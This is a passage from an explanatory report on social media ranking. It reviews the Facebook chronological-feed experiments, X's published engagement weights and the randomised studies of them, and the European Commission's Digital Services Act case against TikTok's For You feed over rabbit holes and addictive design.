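| Share from the other side (normally 20.7%) | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |

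Some of the time that people saved on the chronological feeds went to other apps. Iyer lists increases of 36 per cent on TikTok and 20 per cent on YouTube.

The normal feed contained more insults and slurs than the chronological one, but less material from sources that had repeatedly posted falsehoods, probably because Facebook demoted such sources. Removing reshares cut both reliable and unreliable news, and participants ended up knowing less about current events. Andrew Guess explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. It is less certain that Facebook users in general would lose knowledge in this way.

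Neither experiment significantly changed issue polarisation, which is how far apart people are on policy, or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own side than the other. Another experiment cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another test from the same project. The test reduced what participants saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent and again found no effect on attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of this material. But Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney calculates that this removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day (*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*,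 UTS, 2026).

The samples were large but not typical. Only 1.3 per cent of people who saw the invitation to the reshares study agreed to take part, and participants with the normal feed spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook than the average American user. The researchers weighted their main estimates to make up for such differences, but weighting can only correct for characteristics they had measured.

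### The emergency measures

Facebook limited misinformation in its normal feed more than usual that autumn. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. The 2023 paper on chronological feeds did not mention them. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24 per cent. The drop began on election day, 3 November, so it affected just over half of the experiment.

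They object that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation. Suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the normal feed by 24 per cent for the whole three months and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the chronological feed would have had about 28 per cent more untrustworthy content than the normal one (1.688 × 0.76 = 1.28), instead of 69 per cent more. On these assumptions, the measures explain much of the difference, but not all of it. The result is only approximate, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

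The measures also make the findings on attitudes harder to interpret. If Meta had already pushed the most inflammatory posts down the feed, people had less to gain from leaving it, and the experiment cannot show what would have happened in an ordinary year.

Outsiders know little about most of the 63 changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Facebook demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by its systems, that they contained hate speech or incitement. It also demoted publishers with low quality ratings. It ended some of these measures by early December, before the experiment finished, and brought them back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

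Guess and colleagues stood by their results and said they had presented them more cautiously than Meta had. In the original paper, they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, but readers of the paper could not have known that the comparison feed had changed.

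The dispute widened to include the project's independence from Meta. Meta could reject study designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission". In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the project's academics, rejected the charge that they had let Meta control how variables were coded. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

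### What changing one person's feed cannot show

Even with a normal comparison feed, these experiments could not have tested what the parties told Facebook in 2019. The Polish party said it had changed its posts because the ranking had changed for everyone. When researchers switch a few thousand people to a chronological feed, the party still writes for the millions who have the ranked feed, and its attacks reach both groups. Comparing the groups misses any effect they share. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this objection to the Facebook study. Its own experiment found that X's engagement ranking favoured divisive posts.

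*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that because people influence one another, an effect on society can be much larger than the sum of the effects on individuals. In an earlier Facebook experiment, showing people which friends had voted produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing individuals who did and did not see the message would have missed most of the increase. Influence between people can also dampen an effect.

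Removing a cause may not undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of people who use the language app Duolingo for years and then stop for a week. They would forget very little, but that would not mean the app had taught them little. By 2020 many participants had used Facebook for a decade or more, and three months may be too short to reverse attitudes formed over that time.

These arguments show that the experiments do not rule out a large effect, but they are not evidence that one exists. The results are evidence against the simpler idea that a chronological feed would soon make users less hostile to the other party. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that the test may have been too short, the platforms may have been around for too long, or people may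 get political information from many other places.

### Facebook's ranking aims in 2025 and 2026

Meta no longer presents a drop in time spent on Facebook as an acceptable tradeoff. In 2026 it told investors that extra time and reshares were signs of better ranking, although its own researchers had linked reshares to misinformation. Meta also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so the method Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues had used to identify untrustworthy sources there is no longer available.

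Facebook also says it wants to hear what people would like to see. In October 2026 it began letting users add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Bell (2026), in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, noted that Meta would take such requests "within reason". Typing a sentence is easier than searching through menus, but few people have used ranking controls, so most users' feeds will probably still depend on what they click and watch.

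## X's ranking formula and the randomised tests of it

X has published its ranking weights, whereas outsiders learned Facebook's from leaked documents. The company, called Twitter until July 2023, released ranking code that year and again in 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes X as the only major social network to open parts of its recommendation system. X also lets users choose between a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following, so researchers can compare the two without the company's help.

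### Scoring a post with the 2023 weights

In April 2023 the ranking score was a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of ten actions. The table applies six of the weights, as listed by the software vendor PostEverywhere, to one post and one reader. The probabilities are invented, and those for the other four actions, such as clicking through to the author's profile, are set to zero.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
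|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| Total | | | 0.199 |

This reader is four times as likely to like the post as to reply to it, but the possible reply adds almost seven times as much to the score as the possible like. Doubling the chance of a like would raise the total by a tenth, while doubling the chance of a reply would raise it by two thirds, even if the author never answered. As with Facebook's points for comments, the formula counts an insulting reply as much as a complimentary one.

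CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, counts a reply as equal to 27 reposts. This is twice the value in the table and may come from a different version of the code's notes. CSMaP also found that the data, the trained model and important settings were missing. The missing data may be the most serious gap because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

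### The code released in 2026

On 20 January 2026 X published the code for a new system built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to PPC Land, X's engineers adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Larger releases followed in May and August.

The old system relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features, quantities that engineers chose to calculate, such as how often two users had interacted. X's engineers say they have removed all of them. The transformer instead takes the user's recent actions and learned lists of numbers that represent the user and each post. Training determines which patterns matter. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) explains that the model ranks posts from followed accounts together with posts that a separate search finds elsewhere on X.

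People still set the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions per post. They cover actions such as liking, replying, reposting, sharing in a private message, copying the link, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, also an AI-assisted reading, counts 31 scores in the December version.

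| Action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | Not given |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | No separate weight | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | Not listed | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

In 2023 a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. By August 2026 the ratio was 10 for most posts, but 40 for original posts when the author and the user follow each other.

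The weights multiply the estimated chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are also very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking at all. According to comments in the code, the weights allow for how common each action is.

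After computing the sum, the system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent. The system also ranks some posts by little-known authors higher and spreads out similar posts.

X seems to have recognised that people write posts to exploit the reply weight. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and, according to its notes, does not count predicted replies to them. He could not confirm that the penalty is active, because the final switch is not in the public code. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post. The December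 code has a similar score for finishing a video, but its weight is zero.

Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that X's August release added the system that filters problematic content. X has not published the weights of the model it runs, the training data, or exactly how it assembles a user's history. It has also left out the instructions for the Grok-based checks that label posts, the advertising auction, and some of the cut-offs for removing posts. Outsiders can therefore study the formula but cannot calculate why a particular post reached a particular person.

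They also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to open the whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Ratings of ranked and chronological posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Milli and colleagues, compared the contents of the two feeds in February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its weights. The researchers recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each user's ranked feed, while the researchers retrieved the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order.

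The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings of chronological posts varied. Anger expressed by authors was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological posts. Among political posts alone, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations.

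Ranked posts also expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Because readers' own politics could have biased their ratings, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 judge the posts' text, and the results were broadly similar.

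Participants said, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked feed's posts a negligible 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. In Twitter's own earlier tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Revealed and stated preferences therefore appear to conflict over politics in particular.

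Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. From the roughly 20 posts each person had already rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than X's ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also had fewer posts by political opponents. A Democrat who rejects attacks on Democrats but welcomes attacks on Republicans would therefore get a calmer but more one-sided feed.

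That result may partly reflect the small pool of posts, about half of which came from the ranked feed. Civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. Nobody used either simulated feed, so the study cannot show whether people would have stayed on the platform or changed their views.

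The difference in anger is large and appears under both rating methods, so it is good evidence about what the ranked feed favoured that month. The effect on readers is less certain, because people answered immediately after each post and the feeling may have faded within minutes. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

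*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2023 experiment on whether the ranked feed has lasting effects. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

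The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Chose policy priorities typical of Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
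| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. When researchers test many outcomes, some will look significant by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a p-value of 0.004. That shift is small for an individual but notable for seven weeks of a changed setting. The estimate comes from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed.

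The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation. Both tend to be more stable than opinions about the news. The shift in opinion appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. If that pattern is real, the ranked feed could push the parties' supporters further apart on particular issues without making them dislike each other more.

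### Why turning it off did not reverse the shift

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the other feed. They also came from different kinds of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
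| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts remained almost twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed, but the algorithm increased the conservative share by more.

People who turned the algorithm on encountered more activists and began to follow some of them. The increase was entirely in conservative activists. Following an account still affects what people see after they switch to a chronological feed, because that feed shows everything the account posts. By the end of the experiment, even the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never turned it on. People who turned the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of account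 they followed, so many of the accounts it had introduced to them probably stayed in their feeds.

The levels of opinion fit this explanation. After seven weeks, 33.4 per cent of people who had stayed on the chronological feed had a negative view of Zelensky, compared with 40.9 per cent of those who had switched to the ranked feed and 41.0 per cent of those who had used the ranked feed throughout. Seven weeks may have been enough for new users of the ranked feed to become as negative about him as long-standing ones.

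However, the long-standing users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news than those on the algorithmic feed. Adjusting for such traits did not change the results, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as a wish to control what they see. The experiment did not directly test whether the shift lasts, because nobody in it turned the algorithm on and later off again.

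If ranking has a lasting influence on whom people follow, that could also explain why the 2020 Facebook experiment, which only turned the ranked feed off, found no change in attitudes.

### Less news, but more moderate news

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) audited news on X in late 2023 with 243 users. In the first week, the study's software only recorded the posts that loaded in each person's browser. In the second week, it restricted each person to one of the two feeds, chosen at random, and in the third week it switched them to the other. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, which helps make up for the small sample. The software collected more than 800,000 posts.

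The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would contain less news and would favour extreme and unreliable sources, as well as sources that matched the user's politics. The ranked feed did contain less news, but its news sources were less extreme, slightly more reliable and less closely matched to the user's politics. Participants' opinions of the platform and its news hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues rated the sources of news, whereas Gauthier and colleagues classified posts of every kind, so their results do not necessarily conflict. If a ranked feed replaces many newspaper links with posts by activists, the news that remains can be more moderate while the feed as a whole becomes more partisan. An audit limited to links to news sites would miss most of that change.

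### Whether the feed follows the user's own politics

Much of what people see on X reflects their political leaning, whichever feed they use. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 52.4 per cent in the chronological feeds of Republicans and independents. Ranking raised these shares to 9.3 and 54.2 per cent. The gap between the two groups is many times larger than either change and comes largely from whom people follow.

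The algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side more than those from the other side, for both Democrats and non-Democrats. This is a natural result of predicting engagement from past behaviour, because someone who has replied to one side's activists for years will probably do so again.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers led by Ziv Epstein surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared their answers with the content of both feeds. The ranked feed was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Epstein and colleagues say this happens because people react to things that offend them, and the system treats those reactions as interest.

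Both patterns could hold at once, because an activist on the user's own side may write mostly about what the other side has done, and a post condemning cruelty can score as a post about cruelty. This would also fit Milli and colleagues' finding that the ranked feed contained more attacks on political opponents. None of the studies tested this explanation.

### Separating the formula from the platform

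The popularity of ranked posts follows almost directly from engagement ranking, and the extra anger probably does too. The formula gave replies a large weight regardless of their tone, and Facebook's staff had found similar problems when they rewarded comments. But compared with Following, For You both changes the order of posts and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so some of the anger could come from the added posts. In July 2026, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed a fault that may have put too many posts from unfollowed accounts in users' feeds. Separating the effect of the reply weight from that of the added posts would require an experiment that changed only the weight, and only X can run one on its own ranking system.

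Engagement ranking may also affect what people post, which these comparisons, like the Facebook experiments, could not detect. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2024) analysed an earlier Twitter experiment on 4.9 million users, in which the company showed some people's posts more often for two weeks. Each extra like, repost or reply led the average author to spend only 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. The most responsive 1 per cent spent more than two extra minutes and also posted more, so a formula that rewards provocative authors could lead a small group of them to supply more of what everyone reads. The experiment did not measure whether people became angrier.

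The conservative direction of the political effects is much less likely to be a general feature of engagement ranking, because such a formula favours whatever a platform's users react to, which on another platform could be liberal posts or football. Musk's ownership doesn't fully explain it either, since an earlier study found that the algorithm already amplified right-wing sources more than left-wing ones years before he bought the company. That study used the 1 per cent of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed when it introduced ranking in 2016.

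Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues that Musk would not need to order a right-wing slant. Populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of reactions, so a model trained on reactions would learn to promote them. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the earlier study, but the comment does not test it. Musk's takeover could also have changed who uses X and how often they post, which would alter the training data without changing the code.

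The published action weights contain no term for political leaning, which is some evidence against a deliberate slant in the weights but little evidence about the rest of the system. Political rules can also operate outside the weights. For example, the August 2026 code includes a filter that keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with Brazilian election law, and X has not published all of its rules.

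The two largest studies also describe a system that X has since replaced. The opinions that shifted, on the investigations into Trump and on Zelensky, were about the news of 2023, and the same feed might have changed different opinions, or none, in another year. The finding on anger is more likely to apply to the new model, because replies still have far more weight than likes. That could change if X stops giving posts credit for replies they were written to attract.

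## TikTok's For You feed and the European Commission's case against it

Much of the difference between people's feeds on X comes from whom they follow, but TikTok's main feed, For You, depends far less on follows. It shows one short, full-screen video at a time, mostly from accounts the user has never followed, and adapts to how the user responds. TikTok reaches 170 million people in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026). The Commission enforces the EU's rules for large platforms and in 2026 accused TikTok three times of breaking them.

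### A measurement from every video

For You avoids most of the ambiguity of a missing click on a page of search results. It shows one video at a time, so no video gets less attention because another is in a better position. Each video plays automatically, and the user has to swipe to leave it. Every video therefore produces a watch time, and a swipe after two seconds is a usable sign of dislike, which click logs seldom contain.

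The measurements also accumulate quickly. Users of the Chinese platform in the sleep-reminder experiment received about 400 videos a day in 1.8 hours of use, or one every 16 seconds. At that pace, an hour of scrolling produces more than 200 watch times.

Watch time measures how long someone watches a video, but not whether they keep watching because it delights or upsets them. The Commission objects, in a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more.

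A deliberately simple model shows how this can narrow a feed. Suppose videos arrive in batches, and each theme's share of the next batch equals its share of the watch time in the last one. If a theme has a share s, and the user watches its videos r times as long as other videos, then

new share = r × s / (r × s + 1 − s)

Each batch multiplies the ratio of that theme to everything else by r. The table shows two hypothetical users who both start with one sad video in 20.

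| | Watches sad videos twice as long (r = 2) | Watches them 20% longer (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% |
| After 3 batches | 30% | 8% |
| After 5 batches | 63% | 12% |
| After 7 batches | 87% | 16% |

In the model, a steady difference in watch time is enough to produce more sad videos, even though neither user asks for them. The result depends heavily on how large and how constant the difference is, which matters for interpreting audits. Real recommenders are more complicated because they try out unfamiliar videos and people get tired of a subject.

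### How far and how fast the feed narrows

The Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated accounts to study TikTok in 2021. It programmed one to engage with posts about depression, and 93 per cent of that account's feed was about sad topics within about 36 minutes. The figure appears in a Bloomberg article that nooneplannedthis reposted in *The Headline Shook Me*.

Amnesty International found in 2023 that feeds narrowed more slowly, using more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as were shown to accounts without that interest. Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) reports that,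 in its research in France in October 2025, feeds still led young people from mental-health videos to material that romanticised self-harm and suicide.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The Journal counted videos on sad topics of any kind, while Amnesty counted only potentially harmful videos, a narrower category. The accounts also behaved differently, and TikTok changed its system between the two audits. Both audits found that viewing habits strongly affected the feed, but neither shows how quickly this would happen for users in general.

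Viewing histories donated by users give a more moderate picture. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) found that between 30 and 50 per cent of a person's first thousand videos matched interests the person had already shown. That share covers all of a person's interests, so a single theme would normally take up much less of the feed.

Automated accounts may exaggerate narrowing because, like the first user in the table, they have one interest and never lose it. But an average across donated histories can hide the people whose feeds do become extreme, and an automated account cannot imitate someone who becomes more distressed as the feed changes.

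The donated data on body image is more worrying. Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, compared more than a million videos that TikTok had shown to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The first group's feeds contained 146 per cent more videos about appearance, 335 per cent more about dieting and over 40 times as many that promoted disordered eating. This is strong evidence that vulnerable people receive more of the material most likely to hurt them. It doesn't show how much the feed contributed to their illness, because people with eating disorders may watch such videos for longer.

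### The safeguard withheld from 10 per cent of users

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness, because watching them repeatedly could be harmful. It did not say it would withhold the change from some users to measure its effects.

Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this on 4 August 2026, using a confidential TikTok document from March 2023 that a court had sealed. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that TikTok switched the safeguard off for a comparison group of 10 per cent of its US users, then about 15 million people, including minors. One of the minors was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, whom TikTok's system randomly selected on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide the following month.

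TikTok's staff reviewed his account after Businessweek asked the company about teenagers' safety. They examined 7,563 videos from his last two weeks, about 540 a day. According to two senators' letter to TikTok, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10 per cent broke TikTok's own rules. The staff explained that the company's "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design".

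The document is strong evidence that a real person's feed can become as narrow as an automated account's, but it does not show that the safeguard would have saved him. The 73 per cent includes suicide survivors' testimonies and videos meant to raise awareness, some of which may help people. The staff thought his searches for songs about loneliness and hopelessness had probably triggered the recommendations. The videos that broke the rules are a separate failure, because TikTok should have removed them for everyone.

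People also disagree about the purpose of the test. The document describes a "delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure effects on daily active users and other core metrics. The Next Web's *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (2026) reports that TikTok called the test routine and said it has since refined its testing. Bloomberg quotes the company as saying the test checked whether safety changes were working as intended. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company can use the same comparison group to measure both safety and engagement.

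Companies need some comparison group to find out whether a safeguard works, since it may do nothing or backfire, but that need justifies a small, short test much better than it justifies TikTok's. Kuaishou detected a change of less than 1 per cent in watch time with about 15 million people in 24 hours, while TikTok kept a group of that size without the safeguard for up to a year. Slow effects take longer to measure, but that does not explain why the group had to be so large or include children. A former leader on TikTok's safety staff told Bloomberg that the group was too large and should have excluded minors. The document recommended a group below 1 per cent and a limit of seven days, and noted that even 1 per cent would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update.

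TikTok has not published the results. Because it assigned people to two groups at random, comparing the groups could show how much the safeguard reduced repeated exposure, which would be better evidence than any outside audit. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for the results and gave the company until 1 September to reply. A judge dismissed the Nasca family's lawsuit against TikTok in 2025, and an appeal is pending.

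A second set of tests became public in October. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes newly unsealed claims in the state's lawsuit about a tool for resetting recommendations, called "Algo Refresh" in the complaint. New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, a version that did nothing, then compared their time on the app and the advertising revenue they generated with the figures for users who had the working tool. A product manager allegedly objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control. TikTok replied that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features, and it has broadly denied the state's allegations in court.

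These users had asked for a change and, if the claim is true, TikTok let them believe it had made the change. That is harder to defend than delaying an update nobody had asked for.

### The duty under Articles 34 and 35

EU law requires platforms to deal with such risks before anyone proves an injury. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks arising from their design, operation and use. These include foreseeable harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The services must consider how their recommender systems affect each risk. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

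A regulator can therefore find a breach if the platform failed to examine a foreseeable risk properly or chose measures that don't work. It does not have to show that the feed made a particular person ill or that the content was illegal.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok applied these duties in its 2025 risk assessment. The company acknowledged that personalised recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when each video is within the rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also covers extended use, comparison with others and dangerous challenges. It rated the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely, and lowered the overall risk from medium-high to medium after accounting for its safeguards.

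TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion, which spaces out similar videos on themes that could become a problem in quantity. Isola notes that the company does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok also supports the lower rating with figures on videos it removed for breaking the rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures don't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up. A relevant measure would be how many videos on the same theme a user receives in a row, or in a week, with and without dispersion. TikTok's withheld-safeguard test should have produced numbers of this kind for its American users.

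### The findings of February and July 2026

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that the app's addictive design breached the Act. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. In the Commission's view, these features constantly reward people with something new and put them into an "autopilot mode" that can lead to compulsive use.

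The Commission considers that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use in the company's own data, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also objects to TikTok's safeguards, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender.

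A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that it is by far the most used platform after midnight among those aged 13 to 18 (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). He called the figures "extremely alarming". They show heavy use, but not which feature causes it or how much time the same children would spend on another app if TikTok were less engaging.

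The Commission has more convincing evidence that existing tools are weak than that any particular replacement would work. In the experiment on the Chinese platform, celebrity clips telling people to go to sleep increased late-night use. But those clips were part of the feed, and a break that stops the feed might work better.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. Edward Taelman, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring quoted by Daher, said the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less attractive app, and that the outcome would largely determine how far the Commission can enforce the Act. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), published by the University of Luxembourg, is closer to the Commission's view and argues that design choices are not neutral because they can increase exposure to harmful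 content and distort users' autonomy.

In July the Commission added preliminary findings about how TikTok protects minors' accounts. It also extended its case on addictive design to Meta that month. *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (Moon, 2026) reported on 10 July that the Commission considers both networks to be in breach of the Act as well. TikTok can therefore no longer argue that the Commission objects only to TikTok's design, although the case against each company will depend on its own evidence.

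### The November finding on rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission addressed TikTok's recommender itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It said that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission preliminarily found fault with both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it.

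*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives a fuller account, based on a briefing by Commission officials. The officials said the case was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they knew, the first such action anywhere. They also said the case went further into the recommender than TikTok's recent settlement with the state of Alabama.

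Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data. They also studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in how such systems are designed. One official said they did not need the exact algorithm. This is reasonable, because the earlier audits showed that outsiders can observe how a feed responds to a viewing habit.

The officials deliberately excluded illegal videos and those that broke TikTok's rules. They looked at trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", whose videos may appear harmless one at a time. They were concerned about runs of hundreds or thousands of videos on the same theme. This focus makes it harder for TikTok to answer the case with better moderation, because the videos break no rules. It also means the officials aren't asking TikTok to ban lawful speech. But somebody still has to make the difficult decision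 of how many diet videos are too many, and for which users.

According to the Commission, none of the ways out of a rabbit hole works properly:

| TikTok's measure | What the Commission found |
|---|---|
| Dispersion of similar videos | Ineffective |
| Refreshing the feed | Helps only briefly |
| Pressing "not interested" | Stops working after a while |

The second result matches New York's separate allegation that TikTok presented the refresh as a reset when its effect was temporary. The simple model also predicts a temporary effect. If a refresh returns the sad videos' share to 5 per cent but the user still watches them twice as long as other videos, the share climbs back to 63 per cent within five batches.

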